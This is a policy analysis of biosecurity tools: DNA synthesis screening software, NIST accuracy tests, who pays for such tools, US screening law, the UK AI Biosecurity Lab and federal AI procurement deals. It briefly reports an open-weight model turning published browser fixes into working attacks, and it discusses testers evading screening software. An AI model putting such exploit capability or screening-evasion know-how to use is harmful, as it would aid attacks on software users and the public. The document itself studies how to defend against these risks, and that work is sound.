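For general biology models, the most useful study would be a laboratory trial with three groups, using harmless stand-in tasks. One group would have the internet, another the best open-weight model, and a third the restricted model. The difference between the last two would show what publishing the restricted model might add. If only about 6.6% of people succeed without help, detecting a doubling of that rate would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

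Companies don't yet publish rejection figures, which would help show how much restricting access hinders defenders. Independent testers also need access. NTI warns that limiting it can hide what a model can do from the people deciding how to govern it.

Narrow design tools need to be judged individually because they differed so much in the index. A developer could ask an outside team, working with AI agents, to rebuild a harmless restricted tool from public sources. If the team succeeded within weeks, restricting similar tools would offer little protection. If it failed for lack of data, the developer would have good reason to keep that data under control. RAND is building an observatory to keep the index up to date, with public summaries and more detailed assessments for trusted governments. This should make it easier to check whether a tool has an open equivalent.

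For screening software, researchers could measure how much more often testers evade it after studying a copy, and compare that with how many more DNA manufacturers screen their orders because the software is free. If restricting access to the list of hazards prevents most of the extra evasion, the code can stay open.

The case for publishing auditing programs is already strong, but it is uncertain how much publication weakens the test. A developer can check this with little effort by comparing a model's results on public scenarios with its results on new private ones.

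Whether publishing a weakness in a defence helps attackers more than defenders depends mainly on whether the people who need the fix have installed it. Publishing the fix can also reveal the weakness. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Developers of open-source screening software could face the same problem, which is a reason to get fixes to DNA manufacturers before publishing them, as the Paraphrase team did.

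## Who pays for tools that protect people who never buy them

Somebody has to pay for a fix to DNA screening software before manufacturers can install it. A manufacturer that buys the software gets part of the benefit, because it is less likely to supply a dangerous customer and be blamed for it. But the rest of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, so a market left to itself will tend to provide less screening than the public would want.

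### The pricing problem in invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A screening tool costs $12 million to develop and almost nothing to supply to each additional user. Ten large DNA manufacturers value it at $1 million each, and thirty small ones value it at $100,000 each. The tool is worth $13 million to the forty firms together, so it would be worth developing even if it protected nobody else.

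A company that charged every customer the same price would still lose money. At $1 million, only the ten large firms would buy, so the company would take in $10 million and the thirty small firms wouldn't screen their orders. At $100,000, all forty would buy, but the company would take in only $4 million. No single price would raise more than $10 million.

The company could instead charge the large firms $1 million and the small ones $100,000, which would raise the full $13 million. But it would have to know roughly what the tool was worth to each customer, and large firms would have an incentive to understate that. Public money could also fill the gap.

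| Arrangement | Customers pay | The public pays | Firms with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public money, one price | Nothing | Nothing | None, because the tool would lose at least $2 million |
| Subsidy to a seller who sets the price | $10 million | $2 million | 10 |
| Subsidy to a seller who must charge $100,000 | $4 million | $8 million | 40 |
| Public purchase and free release | Nothing | $12 million | 40, and any other firm that wants it |

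The smallest subsidy that gets the tool built leaves out the small firms, which value it at $3 million in total. Free release would include them but require another $10 million of public money. Developing the tool costs $12 million either way, so the extra $10 million only replaces what the large firms would have paid. The added cost to the economy comes from the harm done by higher taxes. If each dollar of tax costs the economy 20 cents in lost work and investment, free release adds $2 million in costs and is worth choosing, because the small firms gain $3 million. At 40 cents, it adds $4 million, which is more than they gain, so the subsidy is the better choice.

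This comparison leaves out everyone who never buys the tool, and they probably matter most. If one manufacturer refuses an attacker's order, the attacker can try another that doesn't screen, so the first ten of the forty firms to screen may add much less protection than the last ten. That favours arrangements that get the tool to all forty. The conditional subsidy does so for $4 million less than free release, but the seller still owns the tool and could raise the price once the subsidy ended.

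### Free and paid screening tools

DNA synthesis screening is a good test of this reasoning because free and paid tools already compete. The table uses the makers' own descriptions, which the Center for Health Security collected but did not verify.

| Tool | Maker | Price | Shortest match flagged | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Mechanism | IBBIS, a nonprofit | Free | 50 base pairs | Open-source software |
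| SecureDNA | SecureDNA, a nonprofit | Free | 30 base pairs | Open-source program for manufacturers, concealed hazard list |
| UltraSEQ | Battelle | Paid | 50 base pairs | Commercial product |
| Aclid | Aclid | Paid | 50 base pairs, with 30 possible | Commercial product |
| FAST-NA Scanner | RTX BBN Technologies | Paid | 50 base pairs | Commercial product |

A manufacturer can download the Common Mechanism, run it on its own computers and adapt the code. IBBIS also supplies material for checking customers. UltraSEQ compares an order with a database of dangerous sequences, then identifies the organism the sequence comes from and what it does. FAST-NA looks for matches in both the DNA and the protein it would produce. RTX BBN claims that it has a false-alarm rate below 2% and runs about 1,000 times as fast as BLAST, a free public search program that some manufacturers could adapt for screening.

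Besides checking sequences, Aclid's software automates follow-up questions to customers, verifies their credentials and keeps the records that a manufacturer may have to show a regulator. A small firm might pay for this even if it could check sequences for free, because it may not have anyone on staff to do the other tasks.

SecureDNA has the most unusual design. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The manufacturer's computer cuts each order into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a scrambled code called a hash. Making a hash requires a secret key, which SecureDNA splits among several servers. In the paper's example, any three of five servers must take part, and none of them sees the sequence. A separate database holds hashes of dangerous sequences. If a hash from the order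 matches one of them, the manufacturer gets an alert or a refusal.

Hashing the sequences protects customers' trade secrets and hides the list of hazards, even from the people who run the database. Someone could try to rebuild the list by submitting every possible sequence, so the servers limit how many hashes anyone can make. But manufacturers can't read the list to see what is missing.

SecureDNA also shows how little it costs for one more firm to use a finished tool. The prototype could screen 10 billion base pairs a year and cost about $8,000 a year to run. Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of central hardware could screen all the DNA made worldwide for the next five years, and that a very large manufacturer would need about $6,000 of computers of its own. These figures leave out the staff who update the hazard list and help users, and who probably cost far more than the machines.

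The three commercial makers can recover their costs from customers, while the two nonprofits need donors, grants or partners. SecureDNA's developers worked at a Swiss foundation, at universities in Denmark, the United States, Israel and China, and at the China National GeneBank. The Center for Health Security's list includes no prices or user numbers for any of the tools.

Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who have agreed to screen, account for about 80% of global DNA synthesis. This is the best available figure on adoption, but it covers screening in general and measures the share of DNA rather than of companies. An attacker needs only one company willing to fill the order. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) lists the cost of developing tools among the barriers to wider screening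 and supports giving small firms a free screening tool.

### How accurate the tools are

Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues describe how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared the tools by sending developers test sequences without the answers. Every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and labelled more than 97% of all the sequences correctly. The co-authors include people from RTX BBN and SecureDNA, so the comparison probably covered both paid and free tools. If so, a manufacturer can use a free tool without getting a much worse basic check.

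In most disagreements, one tool differed from the rest, either because its developer defined a dangerous sequence differently or because its algorithm worked differently. The same problem arose in an earlier industry project, described in *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, in which four tool developers screened sequences from three groups of controlled organisms and had to settle their conflicts by discussion. An agreed definition of danger would help every toolmaker and manufacturer, but no single company has much reason to pay for it. The same is true of test data. Taxpayers funded NIST's dataset, and rival toolmakers can all use it because NIST published it for anyone to download.

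The first dataset used sequences 200 base pairs long, and good results on those don't guarantee good results on shorter ones, which contain less information. NIST is preparing a version with sequences 50 base pairs long.

NIST has also run monthly tests for manufacturers since August 2025, as it describes in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. IBBIS, SecureDNA and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, distribute 1,000 sequences to manufacturers that volunteer. NIST has chosen 200 as dangerous and 200 as harmless, and the other 600 don't count towards the score. Each manufacturer marks every sequence "flag" or "no flag" and returns the results.

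In July 2026 the median manufacturer caught 96.75% of the dangerous sequences, missing six or seven out of 200. Its overall accuracy was 97.88%. To pass, a manufacturer must catch more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and label more than 75% of all sequences correctly. The second threshold is lenient, because a firm that caught every dangerous sequence could wrongly flag nearly half the harmless ones and still pass, though its staff would have to check many sequences needlessly.

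The results don't show which tool is best, because NIST receives them without names and scores manufacturers, not products. Participation is also voluntary, and the firms that take part are probably more careful than average, so the median is a poor guide to companies that ignore screening.

In June 2025 NIST designed three pieces of DNA that included fragments of the viruses behind mpox and smallpox, as reference material for laboratory tests. It then placed twelve orders for such DNA. In nine cases the manufacturer followed up with NIST before supplying the DNA. In the other three it didn't, because it hadn't screened the order, judged the sequence safe, or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. Good software therefore protects the public only if the manufacturer also investigates what the software flags.

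### What the law requires

A manufacturer might refuse even a free screening tool if using it would cost more in lost business than the manufacturer expects to gain. Gammack, an executive of a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, while a rival that skips it may win the order.

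A legal duty to screen changes this. In the invented example, suppose a law required every manufacturer to screen, and the tool was then worth $300,000 to each small firm because the firm couldn't stay in business without a screening tool. Charging all forty firms $300,000 would raise $12 million and cover the whole cost of development without public money. But this works only if no free tool satisfies the law. If one does, the small firms will use it instead, and the duty will create demand for screening but few sales.

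The United States does not yet have a general duty to screen nucleic acids. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition on federal funding under President Biden, which an executive order reversed in 2025. The 2024 framework let manufacturers screen with commercial services, open-source tools or their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

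On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy, NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that print it, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must run every order of at least 50 nucleotides through a screening tool that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

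The screening requirements should create steady demand from any manufacturer that sells to American universities. If NIST verifies the Common Mechanism and SecureDNA, small suppliers could meet the sequence-screening requirement without buying a licence, though they would still have to pay staff to meet the other requirements. Suppliers with only private customers have no duty to screen and, as NTI points out, little reason to bear the cost.

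Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make DNA manufacturers screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). A House bill from August, H.R. 10197, is in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to agree on a single bill that the next Congress could pass early.

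A screening mandate has unusually broad support. Life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for one in June 2026, in a letter reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Manufacturers such as Gammack's want one too, though a sceptic might suspect that established firms like rules their smaller rivals can't afford. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) counts such regulatory capture among the risks. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would guard against it, and that a mandate would make screening more cost-effective by spreading the expense and ending the advantage of firms that don't screen. A good free tool would also help, because it would reduce compliance costs most for the firms with the least money.

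The foundation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of DNA companies to screen orders and customers by 2030, and it wants to make it hard for an attacker to tell which companies might let an order through (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Certification could work against the second goal, because researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need to know who those suppliers are, and anyone who sees the list can work out who isn't on it. The problem would largely disappear if the law covered every supplier.

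The UK, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins expects American requirements to influence foreign manufacturers anyway, because those that want to sell in the United States will have to meet them. That could extend screening without a treaty, but not to manufacturers that never sell to American customers.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

A mandate can make manufacturers pay for screening, but not for systems that detect outbreaks early. An outbreak warning also protects people who haven't paid for it, so governments usually have to fund these systems. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, will start with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments.

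According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits (prepaid use of its models) to the government's £100 million, and will provide access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will help with research and tools, but the announcement gives no monetary value for their help.

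The lab is part of a £165 million initiative. The other £65 million will go to monitoring for biological threats and to countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury describes the companies' whole contribution as model credits, which is slightly misleading. Computing power the lab could use for its own software would be more flexible than credits it can spend only on OpenAI's models.

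The lab will have a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes that philanthropists will also support it. As a nonprofit, the lab has no shareholders to pay, but it could sell licences or come to depend on its donors. One possible conflict is that the lab will work with the UK's medicines regulator to inform the regulation of AI-designed drugs, while OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind to drug companies.

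### What model credits are worth

The government advertises the lab as having up to £300 million behind it, which counts a pound of credit as equal to a pound of cash. The credit is probably worth less to the lab. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the lab would have spent £30 million of a £100 million cash grant on AI models and the rest on scientists, equipment and experiments. If it gets £100 million in credits instead, the first £30 million is worth as much as cash. The remaining £70 million buys model use that the lab wouldn't have paid for, and some of it might go unspent.

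How much the credits buy also depends on prices that the donors set. At the October exchange rate, £100 million was about $134 million, which would buy about 1.8 trillion output tokens from GPT-Rosalind or 2.7 trillion from GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's published prices. The credits would last longer if OpenAI cut its prices and run out sooner if the lab needed a more expensive new model.

Credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, because a model's list price normally includes more than the cost of running it. Even at face value, the gift is small relative to their budgets. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, so £100 million is about 1% of that. The lab will presumably use its credits over several years.

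The lab might have been able to get some of OpenAI's support without the new gift, because nonprofits can already apply to Rosalind Biodefense for sponsored access. A fair estimate of what the gift adds would subtract whatever the lab could have obtained that way.

Credits are still useful to a lab that designs thousands of possible treatments and checks them by computer, because this could take a great deal of model time. Permission to use restricted models may be worth more to the lab than the discount. But its £100 million of public money has to cover nearly everything else, including salaries and laboratory work. The Cabinet Office's announcement doesn't cover when the credits expire, whether the lab can use them on newer models, or what happens to its software once they run out, so the lab should find out early.

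### Who will own the lab's results

The announcement also leaves open who will own the lab's results and whether the lab must publish them. The government says the work will strengthen resilience in the UK and globally, which suggests wide sharing but doesn't commit anyone to it.

Other British schemes offer a model. The government's Sovereign AI programme makes grants of £1 million to £9 million for datasets and automated laboratories. It may pay all of a project's eligible costs if the results are openly accessible, but typically pays only half on its commercial track, according to GrantFinder's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Open to UK Organisations*. Bind Research, a nonprofit that studies proteins linked to disease, took part in another government programme. Its founders promised in a UK government press release to deliver their tools and datasets as public goods.

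The same principle would suit much of the lab's software. A program that spots unusual patterns in hospital data carries little risk of misuse, and other countries could use it at almost no extra cost. The lab would need exceptions for findings that could help an attacker. It might also need them for vaccines and drugs, because a company may not pay for clinical trials if a rival can then copy the product. A sensible rule would be to publish by default and have the advisory committee approve each exception.

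The donors' terms matter too. If OpenAI holds the lab to its ordinary terms for GPT-Rosalind, the lab won't be able to publish a program that calls the model each time it runs. The government is in a good position to negotiate better terms, and publishing the agreement would make the outcome easier to trust. Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic, was formerly the Prime Minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). That is another reason to be open about the terms, though it isn't evidence of a bad deal.

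### Private investment in Valthos

Private investors have also put money into biodefence. Valthos, a New York company that develops software to detect and counter biological threats, announced $30 million of funding in October 2025. The OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats* (2025) attributes the money to OpenAI, Founders Fund and Lux Capital together. Some reports credit OpenAI with the whole sum. Leodex's *OpenAI launches biodefense program with $30M Valthos investment*, for example, calls the investment the centrepiece of OpenAI's biosecurity work, though it adds that two other investors took part. None of these accounts gives OpenAI's share.

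Valthos had nine employees when investors backed it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Backs a New Venture Trying to Thwart AI Bio-Attacks*. Their large investment in such a small company, made before it had much of a record, is evidence that biodefence can attract private funding. It doesn't show that the market can pay for protection on its own, because investors expect sales, and the most likely large customers for this kind of software are governments. If governments buy it, taxpayers will still have paid for the tool, only later and with a return to the investors.

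Investors can fund a risky idea quickly and take the loss if it fails, which a grant programme often can't do. But they have no particular reason to serve a public health institute that can't afford the product, unless a donor or government pays on its behalf. OpenAI is an unusual investor because it funds protection against a danger that its own models could increase. That may be a responsible use of its money, but it makes OpenAI a poor judge of how much protection governments need to buy.

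### Paying for upkeep

The best argument for selling safety tools is that screening software always needs more work, as the repeated repairs after the Paraphrase Project showed. Suppose upkeep of the tool in the invented example costs $1 million a year. A company could cover this by charging each of its ten large customers $100,000 a year, and they could leave if it did the work badly. If the tool is released for free, someone still has to provide the $1 million every year, and each large manufacturer has a reason to wait for another to pay.

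Supporters of public funding reply that a company maintains what its paying customers want. It may neglect a feature that matters mainly to small firms or to the public, and it may drop a product that stops making money. It also seems unfair to charge public laboratories for a tool if the government paid to develop it, though this depends partly on the rights the government obtained in the contract. Experience so far doesn't clearly favour commercial makers, since both they and IBBIS helped repair the weakness that the Paraphrase team found.

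Public funding is also vulnerable to changes in government policy. American screening policy has changed direction twice since 2023. Under NSTM-6, NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the tools, but only "subject to the availability of funding". A House bill, as published on Congress.wiki, would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's screening work from 2026 to 2030. That is modest for work that every manufacturer and tool maker will depend on, and Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

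The two approaches can work together if public money pays for the parts that everyone needs, including the definition of a dangerous sequence, the test data and at least one free tool that meets the legal standard. Companies could then sell what differs between manufacturers, such as faster processing, connections to ordering systems and help with checking customers. Hopkins wants to expand the American industry that screens orders for manufacturers, and a free basic tool needn't prevent that. Companies would be under pressure to offer something better than the minimum.

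A free tool could take enough customers from paid tools to drive some of the companies that make them out of business, and then lose its own funding. DNA manufacturers would then have to find a replacement from fewer suppliers while still legally required to screen. A government or foundation that funds a free tool should commit money for upkeep several years ahead, or collect a small fee on DNA sales so that the manufacturers who depend on the tool help pay for it.

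## How far a government contract carries a tool

Public money can pay for a tool without making it available to everyone who would need it in an outbreak. A contract covers the agency that signs it and sometimes lets others buy on the same terms. How much further the tool spreads depends largely on who owns the software.

Few figures exist for biodefence contracts. The best-documented case is OneGov, a programme through which the US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases of general AI products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for other federal agencies. OneGov is a good guide to how fast a contract can spread software, although a chatbot for office work needs much less vetting than a biology model.

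### From security check to daily use

A US agency that wants an online AI tool first has to know that the tool will keep government data safe. The federal programme FedRAMP assesses cloud services against common security standards. GSA's *Buy SI*, a guide that uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, tells agencies that cloud suppliers must have FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting it. Each agency also gives its own permission to operate the tool, and it can save money by building on another agency's approval. Even the highest FedRAMP level covers only unclassified work, so an agency that uses classified information to assess biological threats needs further clearance for its tools.

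Companies can shorten the wait by selling through a cloud provider that already has approval. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with Microsoft and Amazon, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. In August 2025, GSA added products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers whose terms it has already negotiated.

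GSA can also withdraw an offer. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports that GSA ended Anthropic's OneGov agreement during the company's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, removing Claude from pre-negotiated contracts for all three branches of government at once.

An agency then places an order, often with a reseller. The reseller Carahsoft had the exclusive right to sell Anthropic's first OneGov offer. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought an 85-day pilot of Claude for $1 in July 2026, according to Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*. The FCC had cancelled an earlier pilot 16 days after it began, when President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

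After that, the agency has to set up accounts and decide what data staff may enter. GSA recommends starting with a small group and measuring the results. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025, about four months after GSA listed it.

### Prototypes and laboratory research

An agency can also pay a company to develop something new. The Defense Department often does this through a prototype agreement, which follows looser rules than an ordinary purchase. If the company won the work in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the department can buy the finished product without another competition. OpenAI's $200 million pilot with the department is a prototype agreement.

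National laboratories often work with companies under a cooperative research and development agreement. The laboratory contributes staff, equipment and facilities but no money, and the company can contribute money and technology. They agree in advance on rights to any inventions and can keep some results confidential for up to five years. The agreement lets scientists try a tool on a real problem early, but other agencies can't order the tool through it. A hospital benefits only if the partners publish what they learn or turn it into a product.

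Lawrence Livermore's work with GPT-Rosalind on medical countermeasures is research, whatever form the agreement takes. OpenAI's deal to distribute its models to government customers through Amazon's cloud, which Buntz also reports, does more to help other agencies buy them.

### The $1 offers

In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. GSA offered Claude at the same price for up to a year, though some later reports give Claude's price as $1 per user. Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini.

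By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). OpenAI reported more than 1 million users across federal, state and local government. Even if all of them were federal staff, they would be fewer than a third of the people with access, though some of the others may have used a competing tool.

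About 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, and weekly active users of its government version have increased about eightfold since February 2026, according to Anthropic figures reported in MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. The figures don't include a total number of users, and some of the growth may come from agencies that switched Claude off after Trump's order and later returned.

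The two biggest offers ended in autumn 2026. The table compares the opening prices with the terms GSA listed in late November.

| Product | Opening price | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude Enterprise | $1 per agency | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

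Agencies now pay for the ChatGPT and Claude tokens they use. GSA (2026) set no minimum order or access fee for ChatGPT, and the Claude deal has no minimum either. Google has extended its Gemini offer twice (FedScoop, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*), and Perplexity and xAI's Grok also still cost less than 50 cents per agency. But a GSA official has said prices will "eventually increase" (FedScoop, *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*).

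Paying by use suits an agency that wants to try a tool cheaply, but makes budgets harder to plan. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. An outbreak could turn a health agency's whole staff into heavy users within weeks, so a biodefence contract should probably include emergency use at a fixed price.

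### What GSA counts as savings

In July 2026, GSA's deputy administrator estimated OneGov's savings at about $1.18 billion, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Seeks to Expand OneGov Beyond Software Purchases*. He described discounts of more than 90% on what many agencies would otherwise have bought. By late October, GSA's estimate had passed $1.8 billion, of which about $1.6 billion came from AI.

In September GSA attributed about $1.4 billion of savings to AI agreements covering roughly 3.5 million employees, or about $400 each. Agencies saved that much only if they would otherwise have spent it. Suppose a tool normally costs $400 per person, and an agency would have bought it for 2,000 of its 10,000 staff. If the agency instead gets it for all 10,000 for a total of $1, the saving compared with the normal price is about $4 million, but the agency spends only about $800,000 less than it would have.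 The other 8,000 people may still find the tool useful.

### Loss leaders

In a March 2026 paper, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, likened the opening prices to loss leaders, which shops sell below cost to attract customers who will spend more later. Federal purchasing rules already warn against "buying in", in which a supplier bids below cost and expects to recover the loss through contract changes or follow-on work.

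Tillipman argues that agencies pay the real cost later, once staff have built the product into their work and would struggle to leave it. She told agencies to settle terms while they still had bargaining power, because it would "not survive renewal", FedScoop reported. Ask Sage, a company that helps organisations use AI and had a commercial interest in the outcome, made a similar case in two formal protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals. It claimed that the deals broke pricing and competition rules and would cause vendor lock-in, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025).

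The first renewals only partly support Tillipman's warning. Agencies kept large discounts and don't have to commit to any spending, so they haven't lost all their bargaining power. But a percentage discount protects a buyer only as long as the list price doesn't rise, and the agreements are too new to show how much agencies will pay.

The clearest sign of dependence is at HHS, which matters for biodefence because it includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other agencies that respond to outbreaks. In October 2026, with the $1 Claude offer about to end, HHS announced that it would give Anthropic a contract without competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* reported that HHS argued only Claude could meet its needs, which included ordinary chatbot work such as drafting and summarising. HHS later said the contract would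 last six months while it arranged a longer-term one.

HHS had managed without Claude during the government-wide ban, as the contracts lawyer David Timm pointed out in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*. Its Food and Drug Administration had also started moving a chatbot called Elsa from Claude to Gemini. HHS could evidently switch, but it found staying easier. The contract is likely to be small, because the purchasing authority HHS cited normally covers awards of less than $350,000. The lock-in here is mild, and HHS could have avoided it by starting the competition earlier, since the end date was public.

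### Who may share the tool afterwards

When an agency buys a commercial product, it normally accepts a version of the vendor's usual licence, and the vendor decides who else gets the product. For example, HHS can give Claude accounts to its own staff, but it can't pass Claude on to a county hospital. If the vendor also hosts the model, the government has no copy to share. Similarly, Tillipman (2026) points out that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon formally allows broad use but leaves OpenAI in control of the cloud system that runs the model.

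Software that federal employees write as part of their jobs has no copyright in the United States, so anyone there may copy and change it. One example is BLAST, a free search program from the National Institutes of Health.

When the government pays a contractor to write software, standard civilian contract terms usually give it unlimited rights in new code, including the right to publish it. If the contractor gets permission to claim copyright, agencies can still use and adapt the code but generally can't distribute it to the public. At the Defense Department, the government gets unlimited rights if it funded all of the development. If the contractor funded part of it, the government can normally use the code only for government purposes for the first five years.

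Spack, a program for installing software on supercomputers, shows how far publicly funded code can spread. Lawrence Livermore developed it with federal money and released it as open source. But a right to release software doesn't mean that anyone will. The national laboratory with the epidemic model, for example, had to keep it within the federal government. The 2024 SHARE IT Act requires agencies to share custom-written code with each other, with exceptions such as classified work, but it doesn't require them to share it with the public.

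### GSA's AI clause

GSA has also written a contract clause specifically for AI. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's system for any lawful government purpose. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's policies (Mondaq, *GSA's New AI Clause*, 2026). That could have been a serious problem for a biology model, whose maker relies on refusals to prevent misuse.

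After industry criticized the draft, GSA revised it in June and issued a narrower final version on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause is a "class deviation" from GSA's regulations, which makes it policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The rulemaking will include another round of public comment.

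The final clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, but it gives vendors more protection for technology they already own, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reported that vendors keep their underlying models, while the government owns its data and any work made specifically for it. A vendor can't train its models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it. To reduce lock-in, vendors must also help agencies move their data to another service in a standard format.

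Owning the custom work may not help an agency share it. Suppose a health agency pays a company to train its language model further to spot outbreaks in hospital records. The agency would own the custom part but couldn't run it without the company's underlying model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that the clause also limits how far the company can distribute work made only for the government, so hospitals might not be able to buy the system from the company. When the contract ends, the company must delete the custom work, including the retrained weights, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise in writing. An agency that wants hospitals to have such a tool should therefore say so in the contract from the start.

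The clause covers a safety or biodefence tool only if a large language model is a material feature of what GSA is buying and will handle government data, so it doesn't cover conventional DNA screening software.

### Who is left out

The $1 offers for ChatGPT and Claude were for federal agencies, not state and local health departments. These departments can now buy both tools at the same discounts as federal departments, but the offers for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity are still only for federal agencies. The discounts don't pay for staff to set up the tools, and a health department that wants GPT-Rosalind still needs separate approval from OpenAI. The available example of state use, a four-week trial of Claude by 34 software developers at ten Utah agencies, has little to do with health. In that trial, 71% of participants reported saving at least 20 hours, according to Business Today's *Despite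 Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

Most American hospitals are private, so they can't buy through OneGov. Veterans' hospitals are federal, and some county hospitals may qualify as part of local government. Other hospitals depend more on grants, and Trump's 2027 budget request would eliminate the Hospital Preparedness Program, which prepares hospitals for emergencies. Buntz notes that the same request spares work on medical countermeasures. An agency could get better tools for detecting an outbreak while hospitals become less prepared to treat the patients.

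Government purchasing also doesn't reach DNA manufacturers. The new federal screening policy pushes many of them to check orders, but they have to find the software themselves. A contract for screening software that covered only federal laboratories wouldn't protect the public from an attacker who ordered from a private manufacturer.

Small companies that make tools have also had trouble selling to the government. GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 but didn't sign its first direct OneGov contract with a small business until October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). Small makers of biodefence software may need a reseller or a larger contractor to reach federal buyers.

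Allied governments usually sign their own contracts. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, has disclosed two small contracts with Anthropic for training and software licences. OpenAI's Government Trusted Access is open to selected allies, but US export controls can interrupt access. They did so with two Claude models until July, according to Edwards's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

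Poorer countries may have neither a contract nor the money for one. They could benefit indirectly if, for example, CEPI used GPT-Rosalind to develop an Ebola vaccine sooner. A US agency's commercial licence doesn't help a public laboratory in Uganda, but the laboratory can download BLAST for free.

### Evidence of use in biodefence

The OneGov figures can't show whether anyone is using AI to prevent or respond to outbreaks, because an employee who drafts emails with Claude and one who uses it to look for unusual clusters of disease both count as active users. The October notice at HHS, the largest public health employer in the federal government, described mainly office tasks.

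Livermore and CEPI use GPT-Rosalind, but neither has reported finishing a countermeasure sooner because of it. In Buntz's view, OpenAI's most concrete laboratory result came from a private partnership with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The two companies used GPT-5 in an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by about 40%. That figure reflects the whole system, including laboratory automation and human work, so it doesn't show how much the model contributed.

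Agencies could improve the evidence without revealing secrets. They could publish how many public health staff use a tool each month and compare how long a routine outbreak analysis takes with and without it.

### Speed and dependence

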